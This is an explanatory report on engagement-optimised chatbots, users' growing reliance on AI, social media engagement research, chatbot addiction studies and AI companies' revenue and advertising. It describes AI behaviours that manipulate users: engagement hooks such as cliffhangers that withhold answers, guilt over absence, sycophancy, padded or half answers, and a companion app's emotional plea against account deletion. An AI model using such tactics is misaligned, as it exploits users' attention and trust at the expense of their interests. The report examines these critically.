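# Engagement-optimised AI products and the growth of users' reliance

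## What is the concern about engagement and growing reliance on AI?

Engagement-optimised AI products are chatbots and similar assistants that their makers design or train to increase use. The concern is that these products lead people to hand over more kinds of tasks, and gradually to accept kinds of help they would once have refused. But people also return to a product and bring it new tasks simply because it works, and from the outside this looks much like the effect of optimising for engagement.

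Hanna, an invented user, runs bookings for a small conference venue. In January she starts using a chatbot to draft emails to caterers. The drafts are good, and she sends most of them nearly unchanged. In March she asks for a note to her doctor's surgery about moving an appointment, and the chatbot ends its answer by offering to explain the blood test she had mentioned. She accepts, and the explanation is clear. By May she is pasting in caterers' quotes and asking which one to take, and before staff meetings she asks the chatbot whether her remarks make sense. In August she asks whether to confront her sister over an unpaid loan, a question she would have found odd to ask a computer in January. One morning in October the service goes down, and she spends twenty minutes on an email that used to take her five.

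The seven heavy users whom Kim, Choe and colleagues (2025) interviewed for *Beyond Tools* described everyday uses of chatbots, such as checking an answer before speaking up in class, talking themselves out of or into impulse purchases, and asking for help with a boyfriend's text messages. They also kept some decisions for themselves. One student let the chatbot plan his trips but insisted on choosing his own laptop because he likes electronics.

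### Five claims

Hanna's year fits a story that contains five separate claims:

1. AI companies gain when people use their products more.
2. The numbers that companies use to track this influence how they train models and design interfaces.
3. The resulting designs lead people to bring more kinds of task.
4. As AI help becomes familiar, people change their minds about which tasks it is appropriate for.
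5. People who practise a task less get worse at doing it alone, which gives them more reason to hand it over next time.

Each of these claims can be true or false regardless of the others. A company might profit from heavy use and still train its models only for accuracy. A design change might double the number of messages Hanna sends, all of them about email. She might ask about her sister and still think it a poor idea to ask. Her writing might get worse while her judgement about suppliers stays as good as before. Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the whole story, which is no better supported than its least supported claim.

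### How companies measure use and act on it

*Engagement* is measurable use of a product, such as visits, messages, clicks or time spent. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defines it more narrowly for social media, as an action a user takes on an item in a feed, such as liking, commenting or watching. The broader meaning suits chatbots better because they have no feed. *Retention* is the share of users who return within a set period, such as a day, a week or a month.

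A company can care about whether users return without caring how much time they spend. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not judge success by time or clicks, but does pay attention to whether people return. It has a commercial reason to want them back. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that as AI systems move "from novelty to habit", use becomes deeper and more persistent, and that this predictability strengthens the economics of the platform. This describes what the company gains from habit, but does not establish whether anyone there designs the product to encourage it.

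The phrase "they optimise for engagement" is vague. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can "maximise" a number at four levels. The number can be a goal for the whole company. It can be a team's target over six to twelve months, measured against a group of users who never received the team's new features. The company can use it to decide whether to launch a feature, after an experiment of a week or two. Or it can be a score that the algorithm is designed to raise. So a company could truthfully say that its algorithm contains no engagement score, even if it used engagement to decide every launch.

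Launch decisions usually rest on an *A/B test*, an experiment that gives different versions of a product to random groups of users and compares what they do. Quin, Weyns and colleagues (2023), in *A/B Testing*, divide the procedure into three phases. The designers first choose a hypothesis, a sample of users, a duration and the metrics. They then run both versions on the live product. Finally, they apply a statistical test and decide whether to give the change to everyone. Suppose half of the users in Hanna's city see an offer of further help at the end of each answer and half do not. After two weeks, the users who saw the offers have sent more messages, so the company keeps the offers. Because the metric was messages sent, this can happen without anyone wanting Hanna to rely on the product. A two-week test would also have missed any change in her abilities that took until October to show.

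Engagement can also influence the model itself through training. A chatbot starts as a *base model*, a program that has learned from an enormous body of writing to predict what text comes next. It can continue a passage, but it makes a poor assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a base model into ChatGPT. Its developers first fine-tune the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, each response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. These scores are *reward signals*, and OpenAI combines several of them, including signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. People supply some of the underlying judgements by comparing two answers or pressing a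 thumbs-up button. Since nobody can rate every response, developers often train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as scores.

The company then builds a product around the trained model. It writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and adds features such as memory of past conversations, buttons and notifications. The company can change the system prompt quickly; OpenAI once edited ChatGPT's late on a Sunday night to alter the model's behaviour. Before releasing a new model, the company also runs an A/B test on a small number of users and looks at how they rate it, which of two paired answers they prefer, and how they use it.

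What users do can therefore influence a chatbot at two points, in the reward signals and in the decision to launch. But ratings and engagement are different. A thumbs-up records approval of one answer, and a model trained on ratings learns to please users, which may or may not bring them back. The offer that led Hanna to her blood test could have come from raters who liked such offers, a line in the system prompt, or an A/B test that favoured them, and she has no way of knowing which.

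### From more use to more kinds of use

An *engagement hook* is anything in a response that extends the conversation or invites a return visit, beyond what the user asked for. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, lists several: cliffhangers that hold back information the model could give at once, unfinished threads that create a reason to return, remarks that make users feel guilty for being away, assurances of always being there, and delight that the user has turned up. *Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, could also keep users talking or bring them back, even if the response does not invite them to.

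Most of these would affect how often Hanna comes back, but the concern about widening reliance is about her *range of use*, the number of different kinds of task she gives to AI. Someone who asks for fifty email drafts a day has high engagement and a range of one. The feature that most directly affects range is the *proactive offer*, in which a model offers, unasked and usually at the end of an answer, to do another piece of work. It can suggest a task that the user had never thought of giving to a machine. It can also be good service, as when a pharmacist mentions, without being asked, that two medicines interact.

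People can come to rely on AI for a wider range of things even when the product doesn't use hooks or offers to keep them engaged. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that general-purpose models can foster an illusion of universal competence. Unlike a spreadsheet, a chatbot lets users ask about a caterer, a blood test or a relative in the same place, and its answers are equally fluent.

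### When reliance becomes too much

*Reliance*, a neutral term, means using an AI system's output or help in place of one's own work or judgement. *Overreliance* is reliance that exceeds what the system's quality or the user's own goals justify. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the research literature usually defines it to include both accepting wrong outputs and delegating where delegation is undesirable. They treat overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is an attitude. A person in a hurry may rely on a system without trusting it much. They also distinguish overreliance, which happens in single instances, from overdependence, a lasting pattern of substituting the system for one's own judgement and learning. Hanna would be overreliant, but not overdependent, if she followed one bad answer about a medicine in an otherwise independent life. She could become overdependent by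 handing over every email for ten years, even if the system never made a mistake.

A doctor could say whether the chatbot was right about the blood test, but the quarrel over the loan has no correct answer to check against, so "the system's quality" is little help there. That leaves the user's own goals as the standard. Anthropic uses this standard in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out the values it intends for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* treats reliance as acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the case changes if they have said they want to improve.

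This seems the right sort of standard, but Hanna may happily endorse in October what she would have refused in January. If using the product changed her mind, her endorsement is weaker evidence in its favour than it would have been at the start.

A user's *view of appropriate use*, her belief about which tasks it is acceptable or wise to give to AI, is worth tracking separately from what she does. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) summarises earlier frameworks that explain people's willingness to hand over a task by their motivation to do it themselves, its difficulty, the risk, and their trust in the system. Familiarity presumably affects this willingness mostly through trust, and often it should, as it does with a new colleague. A participant who tried the prototype assistant in *DoubleAgents* (2025) described stepping in more at first, then planning to let the system act alone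 once it had shown that it could do the job.

Reliance on AI becomes a problem when users trust it more than their evidence supports. If a chatbot has helped Hanna with forty good emails, she has good reason to trust it with the next one, but that is very little evidence that it can judge a family quarrel after hearing only her side. Other people's use of AI can also increase reliance. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that the tools people use to make decisions help form human values and norms, so these are not a fixed baseline for measuring AI. If everyone at the venue checks their remarks with a chatbot before the staff meeting, Hanna may come to feel careless when she doesn't.

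### Practice and the loop back to reliance

Psychologists were studying how people hand over mental work well before chatbots. In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) reviewed research on cognitive offloading, which they define as using physical action to change a task's information-processing requirements and so reduce the mental demand. Examples include tilting one's head to read a rotated image and setting a phone reminder. More loosely, the term means using something outside the mind to reduce the mental work a task demands.

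Offloading is not harmful in itself. A phone reminder, for example, frees attention for other things. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, argue that the effect on skill depends on which part of a task a person hands over and which skill they are trying to build. A student learning fractions still gets practice if they ask how to approach a problem, but not if they ask for the complete answer.

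Lost practice could also create a feedback loop. In *The Cognitive Divergence*, Eliav (2026) hypothesises that better and easier tools lead people to delegate ever smaller tasks, down to a two-sentence reply declining a meeting. The lost practice then weakens the abilities involved, which makes delegation more attractive still. *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* gives this last step some theoretical support. It models people as weighing the effort of setting a reminder against the value of remembering, and in its simulations those with poorer memory offload more. The analogy is loose, because writing a tactful email is much more complicated than remembering an appointment.

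Testing the loop requires a measure of *unaided performance*, how well a person does a task when the AI is taken away. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose periodic "AI-off" checks and a simple rate of change:

drift = (Q(t₂) − Q(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁)

Here Q(t) is the person's unaided score at time t. If Hanna's emails earned 80 points out of 100 in January and 71 in October, her drift would be minus one point a month. This figure measures the direction and speed of the change, but not its cause or whether it matters. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that getting slower at mental arithmetic by relying on a calculator is a minor worry, since the calculator is reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm. They think language models are different, because people use them for writing, reasoning and judgement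 all at once, and the models are not yet reliable across all of these.

### The same year without any tuning

Suppose the company behind Hanna's chatbot had never measured engagement and had only tried to make the answers good. She would still have come back after the first week, and she would probably have got round to the blood test, perhaps a month later. Her trust would have grown, her views would have shifted, and in October the email would still have taken twenty minutes. A tool that was merely useful would have produced nearly everything in her story except the part about design. OpenAI interprets its own return figures as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

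Engagement metrics could lead even a company with no interest in profit to tune its product against its users' wishes, if it took their behaviour as a full account of what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a host who, wanting only to please, refills a bowl of crisps that a guest has emptied. The guest was hoping that someone would move the bowl out of reach, but would have welcomed a refill of salad. In their mathematical model, a user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side. A session on a platform can grow longer because the deliberate side is getting more value or because the impulsive side is making more of the decisions. The platform measures only the length, so it can't tell which.

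Why Hanna's reliance widened and whether that is bad for her are separate questions. A tool that nobody tuned for engagement could still weaken a skill she values, and a proactive offer that was kept because it raised message counts in an A/B test might have sent her to the doctor in time. Testing the cause would take an ordinary A/B test in which all users have the same model but only some receive proactive offers. The test would need to run for months instead of two weeks, and to count kinds of task as well as messages.

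## What did social media show about optimising for engagement, and does it apply to chatbots?

Research on social media shows that a company can get people to use a product more while giving them less of what they want. This applies most directly to companion and roleplay chatbots, where a conversation has no natural end. It applies less to an assistant like Hanna's, because she mostly uses it to finish tasks.

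### A user with two sides

The host who refills the crisps illustrates a mathematical model by Kleinberg and colleagues. A user works through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. If an item appeals to the user's impulsive side, the user automatically moves on to the next one. If it doesn't, the deliberate side decides whether to stay. The deliberate side also decides whether to open the app, and the model treats that side's preferences as what the user really wants.

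Four quantities determine what happens:

- *Value* (v̄) is the average benefit of an item to the deliberate side while it is still interested.
- *Outside value* (W) is what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- *Span* (q) is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate side still wants more.
- *Moreishness* (p) is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side and carries the user on to the next.

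A session has two phases. At first the deliberate side is still interested. This lasts for 1/(1−q) items on average, and the user gains v̄ − W from each. Then the deliberate side has had enough, but the user keeps going for as long as the items appeal to the impulsive side. This second phase lasts for p/(1−p) items on average, and each one costs the user W, because the time would have been better spent elsewhere. Adding the phases together gives:

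average session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

average net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero.

Session length, which is all the platform observes, is a reasonable guide to users' happiness only when users have no impulsive side (p = 0). In that case, a longer span would mean both longer sessions and happier users.

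### Two changes with the same test result

In an invented video app, W is 1, so one unit of benefit is what the user would gain by doing something else for the length of a video. If v̄ is 2, q is 0.8 and p is 0.5, the average user watches five videos they want and one they don't, for a net benefit of 5 − 1 = 4.

The company tests two changes. A wider choice of subjects raises q to 0.875, so that people stay interested for eight videos instead of five. Autoplay, which starts the next video before the user has decided anything, raises p to 0.8.

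| Version | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original app | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Wider choice | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Autoplay | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Both changes raise viewing by half. An A/B test that counted videos would show the same result for both, although the first nearly doubles what users get from the app and the second cuts it by three quarters.

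Suppose the company likes the autoplay result and keeps making the app more moreish. Each change lengthens sessions until p reaches 5/6, when the average session is ten videos and the user's net benefit is zero. If p goes any higher, the user is better off never opening the app, so they stop watching entirely. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They prove that if moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

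Most real changes affect several quantities at once. A funnier video may be both more moreish and more enjoyable, in which case some extra moreishness comes with a real gain, up to a point. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a more general result. Whenever the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best content available, it is more moreish, or it has a longer span but a lower value per item, or both. The second can happen even to a user with perfect self-control. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. In the app above, eight wanted videos worth 1.3 each, instead of five worth 2, would again produce sessions of nine videos, with a net benefit of only 1.4.

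There is also a reassuring result for platforms where nothing is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable. On these platforms, choosing whatever gets the most use is nearly as good for users as choosing what benefits them most. Whether engagement is a safe target therefore depends on the content.

A platform could learn more by surveying its users. Those with autoplay would report that they wanted to watch five videos but watched nine, and the gap measures moreishness. The platform could also track how many people open the app. If that number falls while sessions get longer, the content is probably moreish. Another test is to suggest a break, which would have little effect on users who were still interested but would make it easier for the others to stop.

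### How much use do people want to be rid of?

The model assumes that users judge an app's benefit correctly and that using it today doesn't change how much they want it tomorrow. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested both assumptions in a 2020 experiment. It defined addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which use today increases demand tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

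They recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and asked them to install an app that recorded their screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so their figures for "social media" include ordinary browsing.

To test for habit, researchers offered a random group of participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. This suggests that use was partly habitual, since otherwise it should have returned to normal as soon as the payments ended.

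To test for self-control problems, they gave another random group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. In most cases users couldn't override a limit on the spot. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept these in place through the last weeks of the experiment. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks. People would have little reason to pay to restrict themselves if they were already spending as much time on the apps as they wanted.

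The best-known result, that self-control problems cause 31% of use, comes from combining these two findings in an economic model. Allcott and colleagues assumed, conservatively, that the limits removed participants' self-control problems completely. On that assumption, and ignoring habit, those problems account for 22 minutes of use a day. But using social media today also makes it more tempting tomorrow, so the effects build up. When the model includes habit, with its strength estimated from the experiment, permanently removing self-control problems would cut use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. More than half of that reduction is therefore a projection that depends on assumptions such as how quickly habits fade, though most of the alternative assumptions they tried made the effect larger.

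Participants predicted their own behaviour fairly well. The control group underestimated its future use by only about 4%, and the payment group correctly predicted that their habits would persist. But although the payment group learned of the payments three weeks ahead, and cutting down early would have made the money easier to earn, they made only 12% of the early reduction that the model predicts for people who take their habits fully into account. Users like this might not quit an app when it stops being worthwhile.

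The effect also varies widely between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. When asked about their ideal phone use, about 42% wanted no change and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. The brief estimates that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year in total. Estimates of the value people get from individual platforms range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so someone can overuse a product and still be much better off with it than without it.

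The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys walked them through setting limits, which probably made the tool more effective than it would be in an ordinary settings menu. A bigger problem with using the 31% as evidence about design is that the experiment changed what participants earned and what tools they had, but not the apps. It therefore measures how much people overuse social media, but not how much of that overuse exists because companies optimised for engagement, even though a 2026 verdict held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. Some of the overuse may reflect a more general difficulty with self-control, since participants also said that they exercised too little and ate too much unhealthy food.

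### What Twitter's ranking chose

A useful way to study the effect of optimisation itself is to compare what an engagement algorithm selects for a person with what that person would have seen without it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. At about that time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether the user would reply to a tweet or stay on it for at least two minutes.

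Researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each participant. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. They showed each participant both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including how it made the participant feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers typically vary). But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. After reading them, participants felt worse about the other side.

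Twitter's internal A/B tests had already shown that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. As Milli and colleagues point out, the algorithm therefore matched what people did better than what they said they wanted. Kleinberg's model predicts this kind of gap, but the gap was uneven. People liked the engagement-ranked feed about as much as the chronological one overall, but they liked its political portion less.

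Asking people what they want is not a complete remedy. The researchers re-ranked about twenty tweets for each participant by stated preference and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the participant's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Training a chatbot on users' ratings could cause a similar problem, since people who would rather not see opposing views may also give high ratings to a chatbot that agrees with them.

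The audit captured a single moment, so it couldn't show that the effects last. Its participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on polarisation over periods of up to three months.

### From feeds to assistants

A feed supplies the next item automatically, whereas a chatbot answers and then waits. Once Hanna has her draft email, she has to think of another request to continue, which gives her deliberate side a chance to notice that she has finished. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a similar case in an extension of their model, where users must pick the next item from several recommendations. Having to choose interrupts the impulsive side, but previews of the options can reactivate it. A chatbot's proactive offer looks like such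 a preview, and Hanna can accept it by typing "yes" instead of thinking of a request.

Hanna's tasks also have an end. A better assistant should often need fewer messages, so a company that judged her chatbot by the length of her sessions would penalise it for doing well. The more relevant danger here is that sessions get longer while each message becomes less useful, which can happen without any weakness of will on her part. A chatbot could ask three clarifying questions where one would do, or give half an answer and offer the rest. Hanna would deliberately go along with this because she still needs the email.

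Return visits are a better sign of value than long sessions. In Kleinberg's model, the user's deliberate side decides whether to open the app, so a change that brings more people back has probably made it more worthwhile. This partly supports OpenAI's view that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. But if chatbots form habits as social media does, some of Hanna's visits in October result from her visits in September. That need not be bad for her. Allcott and colleagues note that a habit can reflect learning, and by October Hanna knows what to put in a request to get a good draft.

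Someone could repeat the payment experiment with chatbots, but the results would be harder to interpret. Suppose Hanna is paid to write her own emails for three weeks, and afterwards keeps writing more of them herself. She may have lost the habit of opening the chatbot, and she may also have got quicker at writing emails and so need it less. The second explanation hardly applies to Instagram, because scrolling doesn't replace a skill that the user could get back.

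A chatbot's developer can also control more of what users see than a feed's developer can. Twitter could only show its users angry political tweets that somebody had already written. A chatbot writes each response for the person reading it, and training can change how long, warm or agreeable its responses are. This is a reason to expect larger effects than on social media if a company trains a model to increase use, but it is not evidence of them.

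The comparison is weakest on what users lose. In the model, people who overuse a product lose time, and the experiment measured minutes. Hanna's chatbot saves her time. Even if she used it only when she really wanted to, and every session was short and worthwhile, she could still take twenty minutes over an email when the service went down. The studies of feeds also don't cover the range of tasks people delegate, since someone who spends a second hour a day on Instagram isn't handing over a new kind of task. Social media therefore gives good reason to be suspicious of engagement as a target, but very little evidence on whether people come to delegate more of their lives or change their minds about what they ought to delegate.

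### The dispute over chatbot addiction

Companion and roleplay chatbots are closer to social media feeds, because the user has no task to complete and can always continue the story. Most reports of chatbot addiction come from people who use chatbots this way. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, University of British Columbia, presented April 2026) analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums in which people described their own use as addictive.

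The researchers compared these accounts with a standard list of six components of behavioural addiction: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, conflicts with the rest of their life and alters their mood, and the person needs increasing amounts of it, feels bad without it, and relapses when they try to cut down. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts, 32% conflict with other activities, 23% relapse and 19% withdrawal. One user repeatedly deleted the app and downloaded it again. The symptoms the researchers recorded do not include a need for increasing amounts, which is the component closest to escalating use.

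They classified 125 of the cases as escapist roleplay and 86 as attachment to a companion. Only 13 involved compulsive information-seeking, the type closest to Hanna's use. Nine of those 13 mentioned symptoms, with six describing conflict with other activities and none describing relapse. These numbers are too small to support any conclusion about assistants.

Shen and colleagues trace the dependence to the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with minimal effort, but that would also describe a very useful product. Some of their other evidence points more clearly to design. When users try to delete a Character.AI account, a message warns them that they will lose, among other things, "the love that we shared". It is hard to see any purpose for this message other than to stop people leaving. In UBC's statement about the research, *Are you addicted to your AI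 chatbot?*, senior author Dongwook Yoon blames deliberate design decisions by some companies for keeping users online regardless of their health. The Reddit accounts can't establish how much those decisions contributed, because they record what users believed had hooked them. They also can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers found them by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked".

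*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025) had already objected to the addiction label. It argued that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, which research on chatbots had not provided. It also warned that treating a heavy habit as a disorder could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation. Shen and colleagues present their study partly as a reply, and the accounts they collected do describe harm of each kind. However, the accounts are anonymous, come from people who had already decided that they were addicted, and were not checked by a clinician. UBC itself says that AI addiction is not yet a clinical diagnosis.

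A later review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, described in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026), was closer to the critics' view. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues examined 12 studies of social robots and chatbots. Under their strict definitions, a person is psychologically attached to a chatbot only if they want to stay close to it, turn to it when distressed, treat it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffer when separated from it. Problematic use means losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. The reviewers concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

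This finding comes from a small body of research and doesn't rule out addiction. The reviewers had lost the records of their original search and had to reconstruct the set of studies, which they describe as non-exhaustive. They covered work up to 2025, too early to include the Reddit study. A single verdict on these products is also unlikely. In one of the 12 studies, for example, a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot.

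Some psychiatrists think the addiction framework is useful anyway. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, base their case on emerging clinical observations that intensive use may destabilise vulnerable people, in rare cases to the point of psychotic symptoms. Another argument is that users responded with grief, anger and distress when Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares this reaction to withdrawal, while accepting that it may not be clinically diagnosable. People also grieve when they lose things that were good for them, so the reaction shows how much the feature mattered to its users but not whether they were addicted.

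Poor measurement makes the dispute harder to settle. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found inconsistent terms and frequent gaps between what researchers meant to measure and what they measured. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) rated 16 of 22 empirical studies as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate.

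Part of the trouble came from social media research itself, because many questionnaires on AI dependence are adapted from older ones about social media, smartphones or the internet. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that measures built around addiction symptoms may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence, which means needing a tool to get things done. If a questionnaire had asked Hanna on the morning of the outage whether she felt upset when she couldn't use her chatbot, she would have said yes. Someone who missed a companion they loved would have given the same answer, but Hanna was upset because a caterer was waiting for an email. It would be a mistake to count her as addicted, though she may still rely on the chatbot too much.

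## What do AI companies earn from and measure?

AI companies earn money from subscriptions, advertising, usage fees and contracts with businesses. Longer conversations directly increase revenue only from usage fees, and every response adds to computing costs. But companies tend to earn more from all four sources when people return often and use the product for more kinds of task. Both habits also raise the share of users who return, which OpenAI says it tracks.

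OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion in October 2026, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). The private research firm Sacra attributes more than half of OpenAI's revenue to business customers.

The incentives below are inferences from who pays and what they pay for. A company can resist an incentive, or misjudge it.

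| Source | Does it reward more time? | More visits? | More kinds of task? | Quicker completion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | No | Yes, if they keep the user subscribed | Yes | Yes |
| Advertising | Only if the extra ads cover the computing | Yes | Yes, especially tasks close to a purchase | Not much |
| Usage fees | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unless slow work drives customers away |
| Business contract | Not much | Yes, as proof that staff use it | Yes | Yes |

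### Subscriptions and the cost of an answer

Suppose Hanna pays a flat monthly fee. Over the whole life of her subscription, the company earns on average:

value = (F − cn) / (1 − r)

Here F is the fee, n is the number of responses she gets in a month, c is the cost of each response, and r is the chance that she renews each month. The top half is the company's monthly margin. Dividing by 1 − r multiplies it by the average number of months she stays.

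With invented figures of $20 a month, 2 cents a response and a 90% chance of renewal, three changes to the product would have these effects:

| Version | Responses a month | Monthly margin | Average stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | $14 | 10 months | $140 |
| Longer conversations | 400 | $12 | 10 months | $120 |
| Quicker completion | 200 | $16 | 10 months | $160 |
| New kinds of task | 400 | $12 | 20 months | $240 |

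The last row assumes that Hanna becomes half as likely to cancel in any month, because she would now have to replace a tool that explains her blood tests as well as writing her emails. Her 400 responses are worth $100 more to the company than the original 300 if the extra 100 come from new kinds of task, and $20 less if they come from padding. A flat subscription therefore gives a company a reason to keep conversations short and to widen the range of tasks people use its product for.

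Computing is expensive enough for this to matter. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a news analysis from DeepLearning.AI, gives an estimate of more than $9 billion for OpenAI's computing costs in 2025, against revenue of $20 billion. Friar calls computing power the scarcest resource in AI, but she also writes that OpenAI can now deliver useful answers at "cents per million tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). If each of Hanna's responses cost a tenth of a cent instead of two cents, a hundred extra responses a month would cost the company ten cents, and it would have little reason to discourage them.

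The cost still matters for the most capable models, where companies limit what subscribers can use. In November 2026 OpenAI corrected a billing mistake that had undercounted people's use of its new GPT-6.2 models. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, it told subscribers that they would reach their limits 40% faster on one model and 25% faster on the other. Heavy users may then have to buy credits or move to a more expensive plan. A flat plan with limits is therefore partly a usage fee, since the company saves money when Hanna stays well below her limit and can sell her more usage when she reaches it.

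### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced plans for ads in January 2026 and began showing them in ChatGPT to logged-in adults in the United States on 9 February. They appear on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US. The Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans have none. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the system chooses an ad by matching it to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to. During the test, OpenAI kept ads away from health, mental health and politics.

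ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. By late August OpenAI was extending ads to 31 European countries, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced an annualised run rate of $1 billion, less than 200 days after the launch. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November. The higher figure may only reflect a busy shopping day. Even that figure is about 6% of OpenAI's revenue, whereas Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from ads, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

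Ad revenue is also small per user. OpenAI announced at its developer day in late September 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Three billion dollars spread over 1.2 billion people is $2.50 each a year, compared with $96 for a year of Go. The figure is higher for people who see ads, since many users have an ad-free plan or live where OpenAI has not launched ads.

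In most of these campaigns, advertisers pay for clicks or bid for an outcome such as a sale, so OpenAI might earn nothing from an hour of idle conversation but could earn a click from one question about caterers. If Hanna were on the Free plan, her request to compare two quotes would be a good place for an ad from a third caterer, but her question about her sister's loan would be a poor place for one. OpenAI tells advertisers that in ChatGPT "discovery, consideration, and decision-making come together in a single experience". The more of their choices people bring to ChatGPT, the more advertising OpenAI can sell, so it has an incentive to widen their use from asking for information to also asking what to do.

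Ads also give companies less reason to limit free use, because the revenue helps offset computing costs. Without ads, each extra message from a free user only adds to those costs. OpenAI, for example, lets free users turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The promise costs OpenAI little as long as advertisers pay mainly for clicks and sales, because time spent is then a poor guide to its revenue. According to the commentary in Advisor Perspectives, this is the hardest of OpenAI's promises to keep, which would be true of a feed, where people see more ads the longer they scroll. The cost could rise with display ads, which advertisers often pay for by the view. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT*, reported a test of display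 ads in October.

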